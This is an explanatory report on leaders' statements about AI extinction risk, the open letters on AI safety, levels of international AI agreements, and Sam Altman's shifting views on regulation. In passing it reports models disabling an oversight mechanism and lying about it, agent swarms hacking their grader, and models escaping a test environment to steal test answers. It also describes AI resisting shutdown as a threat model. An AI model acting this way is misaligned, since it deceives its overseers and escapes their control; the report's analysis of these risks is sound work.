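# What AI industry and political leaders have said about extinction risk and international AI agreements

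## What do leaders mean by extinction risk and by an AI treaty?

Since about 2014, executives of artificial intelligence (AI) companies, investors, heads of government and researchers have taken public positions on whether AI could end humanity and whether states should agree to limit it. These are separate questions, since a person may fear extinction but think that no treaty could work, or may dismiss extinction and still want a treaty against AI-designed weapons.

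The systems at issue are general-purpose AI models, software that learns from very large amounts of data to write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers call a model that carries out tasks this way an agent. The firms that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier AI companies. Several aim to build superintelligence, the industry's term for AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. One possible route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry.

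### How AI could cause extinction

The argument from loss of control starts with how AI models are made. Instead of writing a model's behavior line by line, developers use an automated training process that adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model scores well. The resulting model may be misaligned, meaning that it tends to act in ways its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, gives a simple example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. A misaligned system with far more ability than any human, and with access to money, networks and laboratories, might seize resources and prevent its own shutdown, because both would help with almost any goal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature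 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two ways this could end in extinction. The AI might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or it might pursue a goal that does not include human survival.

Every link in that chain needs its own evidence. People live all over the planet and some would adapt to almost anything, so an extinction argument must explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They also deny that every capable AI must seek power. The evidence is better for the early links. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about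 what they had done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in December 2025, still judged that the systems of that time could not cause a loss of control. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt. Amodei argued that a similarly misaligned swarm with greater capabilities could have done catastrophic damage, though such damage would still be far short of extinction.

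People could misuse an AI even if it follows their instructions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, distinguishes the danger that AI could enable non-experts to make existing weapons from the danger that it could help experts create new ones. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has warned that an adversary could use superintelligence to design a bioweapon, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. But even Scher and colleagues, who want development halted, think humanity would probably survive misuse. So a leader who warns about engineered diseases is warning of mass death, but has not claimed that AI might cause human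 extinction.

Competition makes both dangers worse because safeguards take time and money. A company that waits to test a model may lose customers to one that does not, and a government that restrains its own companies may see a rival's companies catch up. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They call this a collective action problem, in which everyone might prefer a slower race but nobody gains much by slowing down alone. This is also the main reason to want an agreement between states, since a national law restrains only one side.

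### What a probability of doom has to specify

Extinction means that all humans die. Existential risk is broader, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for a desirable future. Sienicki and Sienicki accordingly list two outcomes besides extinction: an irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, but have no meaningful influence over where civilization goes.

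"Catastrophe" is an even looser term. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but humanity would recover from it. Writers on AI risk do not distinguish between these terms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in one article. To avoid this confusion, the paper reserves "existential" for extinction. The wider sense seems more useful for reading leaders' statements, because it also covers the fear that machines will permanently rule over living people, which "extinction" leaves out.

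P(doom) is shorthand for the probability a person assigns to AI ending in disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can refer to different scenarios and that there is no standard method for estimating the number. A usable estimate needs to specify at least an event and a time limit.

Take a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and assume that every year is equally dangerous. If *h* is the chance of extinction in any one year, given survival until then, the chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − *h*)¹⁰. Setting that equal to 0.9 gives *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.0105. That is a little over 1% a year. (The even spread is an assumption. Someone who expects superintelligence in year six would put most of the risk there.)

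In September 2026, a departing Anthropic employee said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, responded by putting his own figure above 10% within ten years, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blog post hostile to Anthropic. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a lower estimate from users of the forecasting site Metaculus. As of March 2026, their mean estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The gap between 10% and 3% is larger than it looks because the estimates cover different periods. Spread evenly, Hubinger's figure is more than 1% a year, at least 25 times the Metaculus figure of roughly 0.04% a year over 74 years.

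No such comparison is possible with "a 10% chance that things go badly". Amodei has given 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a 20% probability of a catastrophic outcome. As Scher and colleagues quote them, neither gives a time frame, and both estimates include outcomes that people would survive. If a speaker's 10% covers the next hundred years, and only 2 of the 10 percentage points are for extinction, the annual risk of extinction is about 0.02%. That is about a fiftieth of the risk in the ten-year case, though both estimates could be reported as "10%".

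An estimate can also depend on a condition that isn't clear from the number alone. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. A respondent who answered 10% and thought such AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 would have an overall estimate of 5% for that date. Leaders' estimates also depend on what they expect people to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that developers and governments can change the odds. An executive might therefore lower her estimate after a new safety law passes without changing her mind about the technology.

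### Kinds of instrument and levels of agreement

A treaty binds the states that join it under international law, though the word is also used loosely for almost any agreement between governments. A political declaration is a joint statement that governments can ignore without breaking any law. A technical standard is an agreed method for building or testing something, such as the voluntary standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develops for AI. An incident hotline is only a channel for officials to reach each other when something goes wrong. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set one up for AI incidents, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

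Companies cannot make treaties, but they can make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. One example is the accord that technology executives signed on September 29, 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). A leader's voluntary promise can differ widely from the rule he proposes. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

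To compare what leaders want from states, it helps to set the content of their proposals on a scale.

| Level | What the speaker wants states to agree on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | "Any deal would only slow us down" |
| 1 | Talks and hotlines | The US–China channel for AI incidents |
| 2 | Shared tests, or bans on narrow dangerous uses | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons |
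| 3 | Verified limits on the pace or scale of development | A speed limit on recursive self-improvement |
| 4 | A ban on superintelligence until conditions are met | The draft by Scher and colleagues |

Amodei's list of possible agreements follows much the same order. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he thought a ban on narrow uses such as biological weapons was the most feasible, shared testing before release was harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI was harder still. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes "red lines" that would constrain capabilities such as unauthorized self-replication and help with weapons. These also belong at level 2.

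Two terms used at level 3, "pause" and "pacing", are easy to confuse. A pause halts the training of more capable models for a set time or until someone meets a condition. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without halting it, and Amodei said explicitly that he did not mean an end to training. Either counts as level 3 only if states agree to it and can verify it. A national waiting period, however strict, does not qualify because it is domestic law, and a mutual promise to slow down that nobody can verify is closer to level 1.

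Most of the difficulty is in verifying compliance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that countries need justified confidence that others comply, because they will not trust each other to enforce the rules on themselves. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on counting computation. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴, four times the upper limit. Inspectors would trace the specialized chips on which companies train AI, and nobody could keep more than 16 leading chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The draft also restricts some research, because more efficient training methods would undermine a limit on computation. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and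 whistleblowers to detect banned research, which looks like the weakest part of the scheme because ideas are easier to hide than chips.

An agreement's level does not determine whether it is legally binding. States could set up a hotline through a binding treaty or announce a ban on superintelligence in a non-binding declaration. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which is level 4, but the statement did not specify which instrument should establish it.

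### "Super Intelligence" in American official texts

Level 4 depends on the industry's meaning of superintelligence, but the US government now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean any AI, including a program that recommends films. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explained that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set.

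The order doesn't change existing statutes, regulations or contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Usage still varies, with the State Department using both terms on one web page and California's governor telling state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

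An American official who announces talks on "Super Intelligence" therefore means talks on AI in general. Senator Bernie Sanders evidently used the word in the industry's sense when he called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, because otherwise he would have been asking for a ban on all AI. The two terms differ only in their capital letters and the space between the words, so they sound the same when spoken.

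### Three kinds of inconsistency

Leaders who have spoken about AI for a decade have contradicted themselves, or seem to have. A leader may change their view with or without acknowledging it. Their actions can also conflict with their statements even if their view hasn't changed.

A hypothetical executive says in 2023, "There is a 10% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong, and governments should agree to verified limits on the largest training runs." In 2026 she says, "I put extinction within ten years at 2%. An international limit on training would let our rivals overtake us."

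Her first estimate, 10%, covers every kind of catastrophe and has no date, while her second, 2%, covers extinction within a decade. She could have believed both at the same time, so the two figures don't show that her estimate has fallen. She did change her view of the remedy, asking for level 3 in 2023 and rejecting it in 2026. She may still want shared tests or a hotline, so it would be wrong to put her at level 0.

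She acknowledges the change if she says something like "I argued for limits in 2023, and I have since concluded that nobody can verify them," which also gives a reason that others can examine. The change is unacknowledged if she says she has always opposed such limits, or if she never mentions the earlier statement. That finding is provisional, because she may have explained herself in an interview that nobody has checked.

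Her conduct could conflict with her words even if she never spoke publicly again. If her company trained ever larger models throughout 2023, that alone would not be a conflict, because she asked for a limit on everyone and never offered to stop alone. But if the company lobbied that year to keep limits on training runs out of an international agreement, it worked against what she had requested. Her conduct would also conflict with her words if she had promised to delay her next model whatever her rivals did, and then released it on schedule.

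## What did the signers of the open letters and joint statements agree to?

Between 2017 and 2026, researchers and executives signed seven prominent texts, or series of texts, about AI risk. The requests in these texts range from good conduct in research to a ban on superintelligence. A signature is good evidence that the signer accepts the text, but poor evidence of what else they believe.

### The Asilomar principles and the call for a pause

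In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference for more than 100 researchers and other thinkers at Asilomar in California. They drew up 23 principles for AI research. According to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 researchers in AI and robotics and 3,923 other people signed the principles, including Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

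The first principle says the goal of research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence", which hardly anyone would oppose. Later principles call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and for strict controls on AI that improves itself. But signers did not have to say how large they thought the risks were. Yann LeCun, a leading researcher who doubts that AI is an existential risk, could therefore agree to the principles as easily as Musk, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *The Asilomar AI Principles* reads them as showing a need for global standards to prevent an AI arms race. Even on that generous reading, they reach level 2 at most, and they name no instrument. A California resolution, available on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, quoted the principles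 in its preamble.

The Future of Life Institute's next major letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), was far more specific. Its signers asked AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. OpenAI had written that developers of the most advanced systems might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use. The signers replied, "That point is now." They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) reported that they also asked for liability rules, public money for safety research and new regulators.

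This falls short of level 3, though it sounded drastic. The signers addressed companies first and governments second, and they did not ask governments to agree on anything with each other.

The Future of Life Institute counts 31,810 signatures. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. Musk, who was founding xAI at around the same time, was the only leader of an AI company to sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign, and no major company paused, though Amodei proposed a slowdown three years later.

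Some readers took the letter as an attack on AI research in general. The organizers replied two days later, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that they did not want to stop all research or the use of products already on the market. But their reply made the scope of the pause ambiguous, because the FAQ covers models "larger" than GPT-4, whereas the letter covers systems "more powerful" than it. A company could satisfy the FAQ's version by training a smaller but more capable model. The organizers also warned that their answers did not necessarily reflect the signers' views, so it is unclear which version the 31,810 people who signed had in mind.

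Another objection was that the letter focused on the wrong problem. The journalist Ezra Klein had argued that the business models behind AI deserved more attention, since a system that relies on advertising might learn to manipulate people however slowly it was developed. *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms*, a column from 2023, grants the point but still backs the pause, because change could soon come faster than society can process it. The two arguments can both be right, though a six-month pause would have done nothing about advertising.

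### One sentence on extinction

On May 30, 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement that was only one sentence long. Its signers agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority for the whole world, and they compared that risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

This time the heads of the companies signed. *Statement on AI Extinction* lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, along with executives from Microsoft and Google and two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. It also notes that nobody signed for Meta. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, hundreds of people signed the sentence in all, and the center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

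Three chief executives who had not signed the request to stop training thus signed a warning about human extinction. These choices are consistent because the warning only ranks a risk. A signer need not believe that the risk is large, that it is close or that any particular remedy would work. Someone who puts extinction at 1% this century and opposes all treaties and someone who wants every AI data center shut down could both sign it honestly. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't show how strict a remedy signers support either, since states handle nuclear weapons partly through treaties with inspections and have nothing as strict for pandemics. The warning therefore can't be assigned a level on the scale.

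The Center for AI Safety kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short on purpose. In the preamble, it explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern, meaning that everyone would know it and know that everyone else knew it too. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went further in the press release, saying that reducing the risk would require global action on the scale of the effort to prevent nuclear war. This was his own comment, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the view of Altman or Amodei.

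### Western and Chinese scientists, and the red lines

News coverage of the extinction sentence featured mainly company heads, none of whom ran a Chinese company. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), small meetings at which senior scientists from China and the West negotiate and sign a statement, were meant to fill that gap. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. A fifth meeting followed in London. Bengio, Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, were founding members. Hinton joined for the Beijing meeting.

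The Beijing statement is the most concrete. Its signers wanted red lines against AI that copies or improves itself and against AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction, according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024), which puts the statement at level 2. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* reported that they compared the cooperation they wanted to the contacts between scientists and governments that helped avert nuclear war in the Cold War. In Venice the scientists called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country benefits from it whoever pays, according to Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). In London they concentrated on misuse and called on states to recognize a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's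 *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Rival governments can accept this much more easily than a limit on their own AI.

It is hard to tell how much the dialogues have influenced governments. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for their policies. Both accounts come from people involved in the meetings, and neither includes an example of a policy that changed.

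Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on September 22, 2025, during the General Assembly's high-level week. Three research organizations ran the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. More than 200 people signed, including ten Nobel laureates, and over 70 organizations backed the call, according to *Global Call for Binding AI Red Lines by 2026*. Hinton and Bengio signed. So did several people from the AI companies, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, according to *Ai global red lines extreme risk united nations*.

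The signers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. They did not say what the lines should be. *Global call for AI red lines* lists possible lines that the campaign suggested, from AI in nuclear warfare and bioweapon design to social scoring and the impersonation of humans. Some would restrict what people may do with AI, while others would restrict what an AI system may do even when somebody asks it to, and the two kinds need different enforcement. A government can punish a police force that runs a banned surveillance program, but enforcing a rule that no system may copy itself requires testing the system.

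The form of the agreement is also unclear. Headlines about the launch described the red lines as "binding", but the reports also quoted a request for an "international political agreement", which could be a declaration with no legal force. All the examples fit level 2. By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had announced no such agreement.

### A prohibition with two conditions

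On October 22, 2025, a month after the Red Lines call, the Future of Life Institute published the only one of the seven texts at level 4. Its signers want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

Anyone can sign, and over 15,000 people did on the first day. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute's own list had 134,015 by June 2026. The signers are an unusually broad group, including Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak, as well as Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with Prince Harry. The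 first ten names displayed on the campaign's website did not include the head of any frontier AI company.

Russell called the text "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures, in remarks reported in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. His description is milder than what he signed, because adequate safety measures would satisfy the first condition at best, and the prohibition would remain until the public also agreed.

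The signers did not say how to test whether either condition has been met. They did not specify who would measure a scientific consensus, whether "public" means Americans or everyone, which body would lift the prohibition, or how a regulator could recognize in advance that a training run would produce superintelligence. Critics complained that a demand this general is not a policy. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post in support, answers that people can oppose an action under present conditions without having drafted the law against it, and that the first task is to make the opposition common knowledge. This is a fair defense of signing, but it gives a government little help in deciding what to do next.

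### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. A week later, employees of several AI companies published the most recent of these texts, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organize it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

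The employees warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to back work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted to be able to slow down later but did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers asked for the tools that a level 3 agreement on the scale would need, but not for the agreement itself.

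The number of signatures rose quickly, so reports give different totals. A copy of the list saved on launch day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The statement's own page showed 1,171 a day later. Notebookcheck counted 1,293 on July 30, and the programmer Simon Willison found 1,324 by August 2. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was among the signers.

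The launch-day signers included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Andrew Trask compared slightly later counts with staff totals from LinkedIn and calculated that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI operation, as thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The share was much higher among senior leaders. Amodei signed with several of his co-founders, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

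The two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, then endorsed the letter. Anthropic said "We support this petition" and pointed to its own research on AI that improves itself. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI if "at some point in the future" progress became too fast, and offered to help the US government and other labs develop ways to do so. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he also wants governments, not any one company, to hold the tools and make the decisions.

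The letter does not specify the tools, who would use them, what would trigger a slowdown or whether China has to take part. Signers disagreed widely in their personal comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing "could do more harm than good" but prefers a planned attempt to a panicked one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and opposes slowing down while competitors advance. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

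Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the letter progress but thought its language far too soft. He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would close it, and would not begin a joint statement by praising its potential for better commutes. He would have asked for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". In reply, thezvi, who also wanted stronger language, said that many people would not have signed if the letter had said "stop", and that the ambiguity was deliberate because it let people support preparations without agreeing on the danger. The ambiguity was probably good tactics, but it also means that nobody can tell from the 1,324 signatures how many employees fear extinction, a word that does not appear in the letter.

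Other critics attacked the signers' motives. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked them for asking the government to stop work they were doing themselves. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, objected that the two leading labs wanted global constraints on a whole sector, and that these would not bind China and would leave America more vulnerable. Part of his complaint was regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected these objections and added that people as senior as the signers could have proposed a date or a first draft of the criteria.

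The signers answer Sinofsky by pointing to the collective action problem a company faces if it stops alone. Vie McCoy of OpenAI said the signers are asking the government for something labs cannot do on their own. Her colleague Dean Ball argued that a deal between Washington and Beijing would be enough to begin with. The timing was poor for such a deal, since China's commerce ministry had accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" the day before publication. The request is too vague to test the charge of regulatory capture. That would depend on whether the eventual rules restrain the largest companies at least as much as their smaller rivals.

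Some politicians and analysts took up the idea within weeks. On September 3, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the labs to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the U.S. and Chinese governments to discuss pacing at their talks that month.

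### Who signed what, and what a missing name means

In the table, "no" means the person could have signed but was not on the public list of signers. "n/a" means they could not sign because they did not work for a frontier company. An empty cell means unknown.

| | Asilomar 2017 | Pause 2023 | Extinction 2023 | Dialogues 2023– | Red Lines 2025 | Superintelligence 2025 | Pacing 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
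| Elon Musk | yes | yes | | | | | no |
| Sam Altman | | no | yes | | | | no |
| Dario Amodei | | no | yes | | | | yes |
| Demis Hassabis | | no | yes | | | | no |
| Yann LeCun | yes | | no | | | | |
| Wojciech Zaremba | | | | | yes | | yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | | | yes | yes | yes | yes | n/a |
| Yoshua Bengio | | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | n/a |
| Stuart Russell | | yes | | yes | | yes | n/a |
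| Andrew Yao | | | | yes | | | n/a |

Altman's row shows why a "no" is weak evidence of a person's views. He did not sign the 2023 pause letter, but he signed the extinction sentence two months later, which rules out the explanation that he saw no danger worth a warning. He also did not sign the 2026 letter, which his company endorsed and helped to write. A chief executive may prefer to speak through the company, or may think that employees should be the ones to sign a letter from employees. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who did sign, commented that Hassabis had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

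Many people never see a letter before it is published, and others may fear their employer's reaction. Almost a quarter of the launch-day signers in 2026 withheld their names, so someone who isn't on the named list may still have signed.

A pattern across a whole company is more informative. Executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the extinction sentence, but none from Meta did. This was probably not by chance, especially as LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had often publicly rejected the idea that AI poses an extinction risk. By 2026 Meta's new chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, was among the first names on the pacing letter. But Zhao signed as an individual, and Meta did not endorse the letter, although OpenAI and Anthropic did.

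## How has Sam Altman's position changed since 2015?

Since early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman has described what he wants governments to do in blog posts and testimony. The letters he did and did not sign reveal little about this. He reversed his position on licensing in 2025, and OpenAI has since moved partway back toward his earlier one. He has more consistently supported an international body, though the powers he proposes for it vary from one statement to the next.

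The levels below are those of the five-step scale, and a dash means that the statement contained no request for an agreement between states.

| Date | Audience | Risk described | What Altman or OpenAI wanted | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Readers of his blog | Extinction | Similar regulation by every government | – |
| May 16, 2023 | A Senate panel with a Democratic chair | "Significant harm to the world" | A US licensing agency, and standards with global effect | 2 |
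| May 22, 2023 | Readers of OpenAI's website | Existential risk | An international inspectorate, perhaps a yearly cap on progress | 3 |
| May 8, 2025 | A Senate panel with a Republican chair | None in his opening statement | No government approval before release | – |
| June 8, 2026 | Readers of OpenAI's website | Catastrophic risk | An international organization able to slow development | 3, if it can verify |
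| September 2026 | Congress and the public | Loss of human control | Mandatory US rules, shared criteria for slowing or stopping | 2 or 3 |

### Two blog posts from 2015

In early 2015 Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called the development of superhuman machine intelligence, his term for superintelligence, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He meant literal extinction, and contrasted this threat with an engineered virus, which he thought was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone.

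Altman argued that a machine could endanger people without being malicious. While pursuing some unrelated goal, it might take resources that people depend on, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He thought people might not be able to survive such a machine, but he gave no probability and found it hard to have a strong opinion on whether it was ten or a hundred years away.

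In a second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman said the United States and every other government should regulate the technology. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered the post in the first week of March. He said the American regulator would have to be a new agency because the technology industry no longer trusted the existing government. Companies would periodically show the agency what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. Past a certain point in development, the rules might require companies to work on computers with no network connection, submit parts of their code to outside reviewers, and have a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement. Altman doubted that these measures would prevent more than accidental errors.

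Altman wanted similar laws everywhere but did not ask governments to agree on them with each other, so his proposal falls outside the scale. He also addressed the objection that regulation would slow American companies and let someone else get there first. He didn't think "a little bit of regulation" would cancel out the companies' head start and concentration of talent, though ten years later he came close to making the same objection himself. He thanked several people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei.

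### Licenses and inspectors in 2023

On May 16, 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 line about humanity's existence back to him and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman did not correct him, but talked about jobs and advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

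Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside Altman, said he doubted that Altman's worst fear was unemployment and pointed out that Altman had never named it. Altman then said he feared the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and added that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". SecurityWeek noted that he mostly avoided specifics, though he later asked for safeguards against models that could copy themselves and escape.

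Altman's Senate testimony was far milder than what he had written in 2015. He seems to have been cautious because the senators had come to talk about jobs, elections and copyright. He was probably still worried about extinction, since he signed the one-sentence warning about it two weeks later.

He was much less cautious about the remedy. In Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, he said his first step would be to set up a new agency. Developers would need its license for any project "above a certain scale of capabilities", and the agency could withdraw the license. He also wanted federal safety standards and independent audits.

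Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI licensing to nuclear power, where he said nobody can build a reactor without a license from a commission. He asked whether the tools Altman was creating should need a license too, and Altman said yes. Altman also agreed that the licensing agency should be able to put a company out of business. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, opposed a new agency and wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, so Altman was asking for more regulation than the industry commonly supported.

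As a model for the rest of the world, Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. He admitted that calling for something similar "sounds naive", but argued it could work because few companies can make the necessary chips and the United States has power over those companies. When Graham brought up China, Altman said the arrangement did not have to be a world organization, as long as some standards or controls had global effect. This position is level 2 because he described shared standards but no limit on the pace of development.

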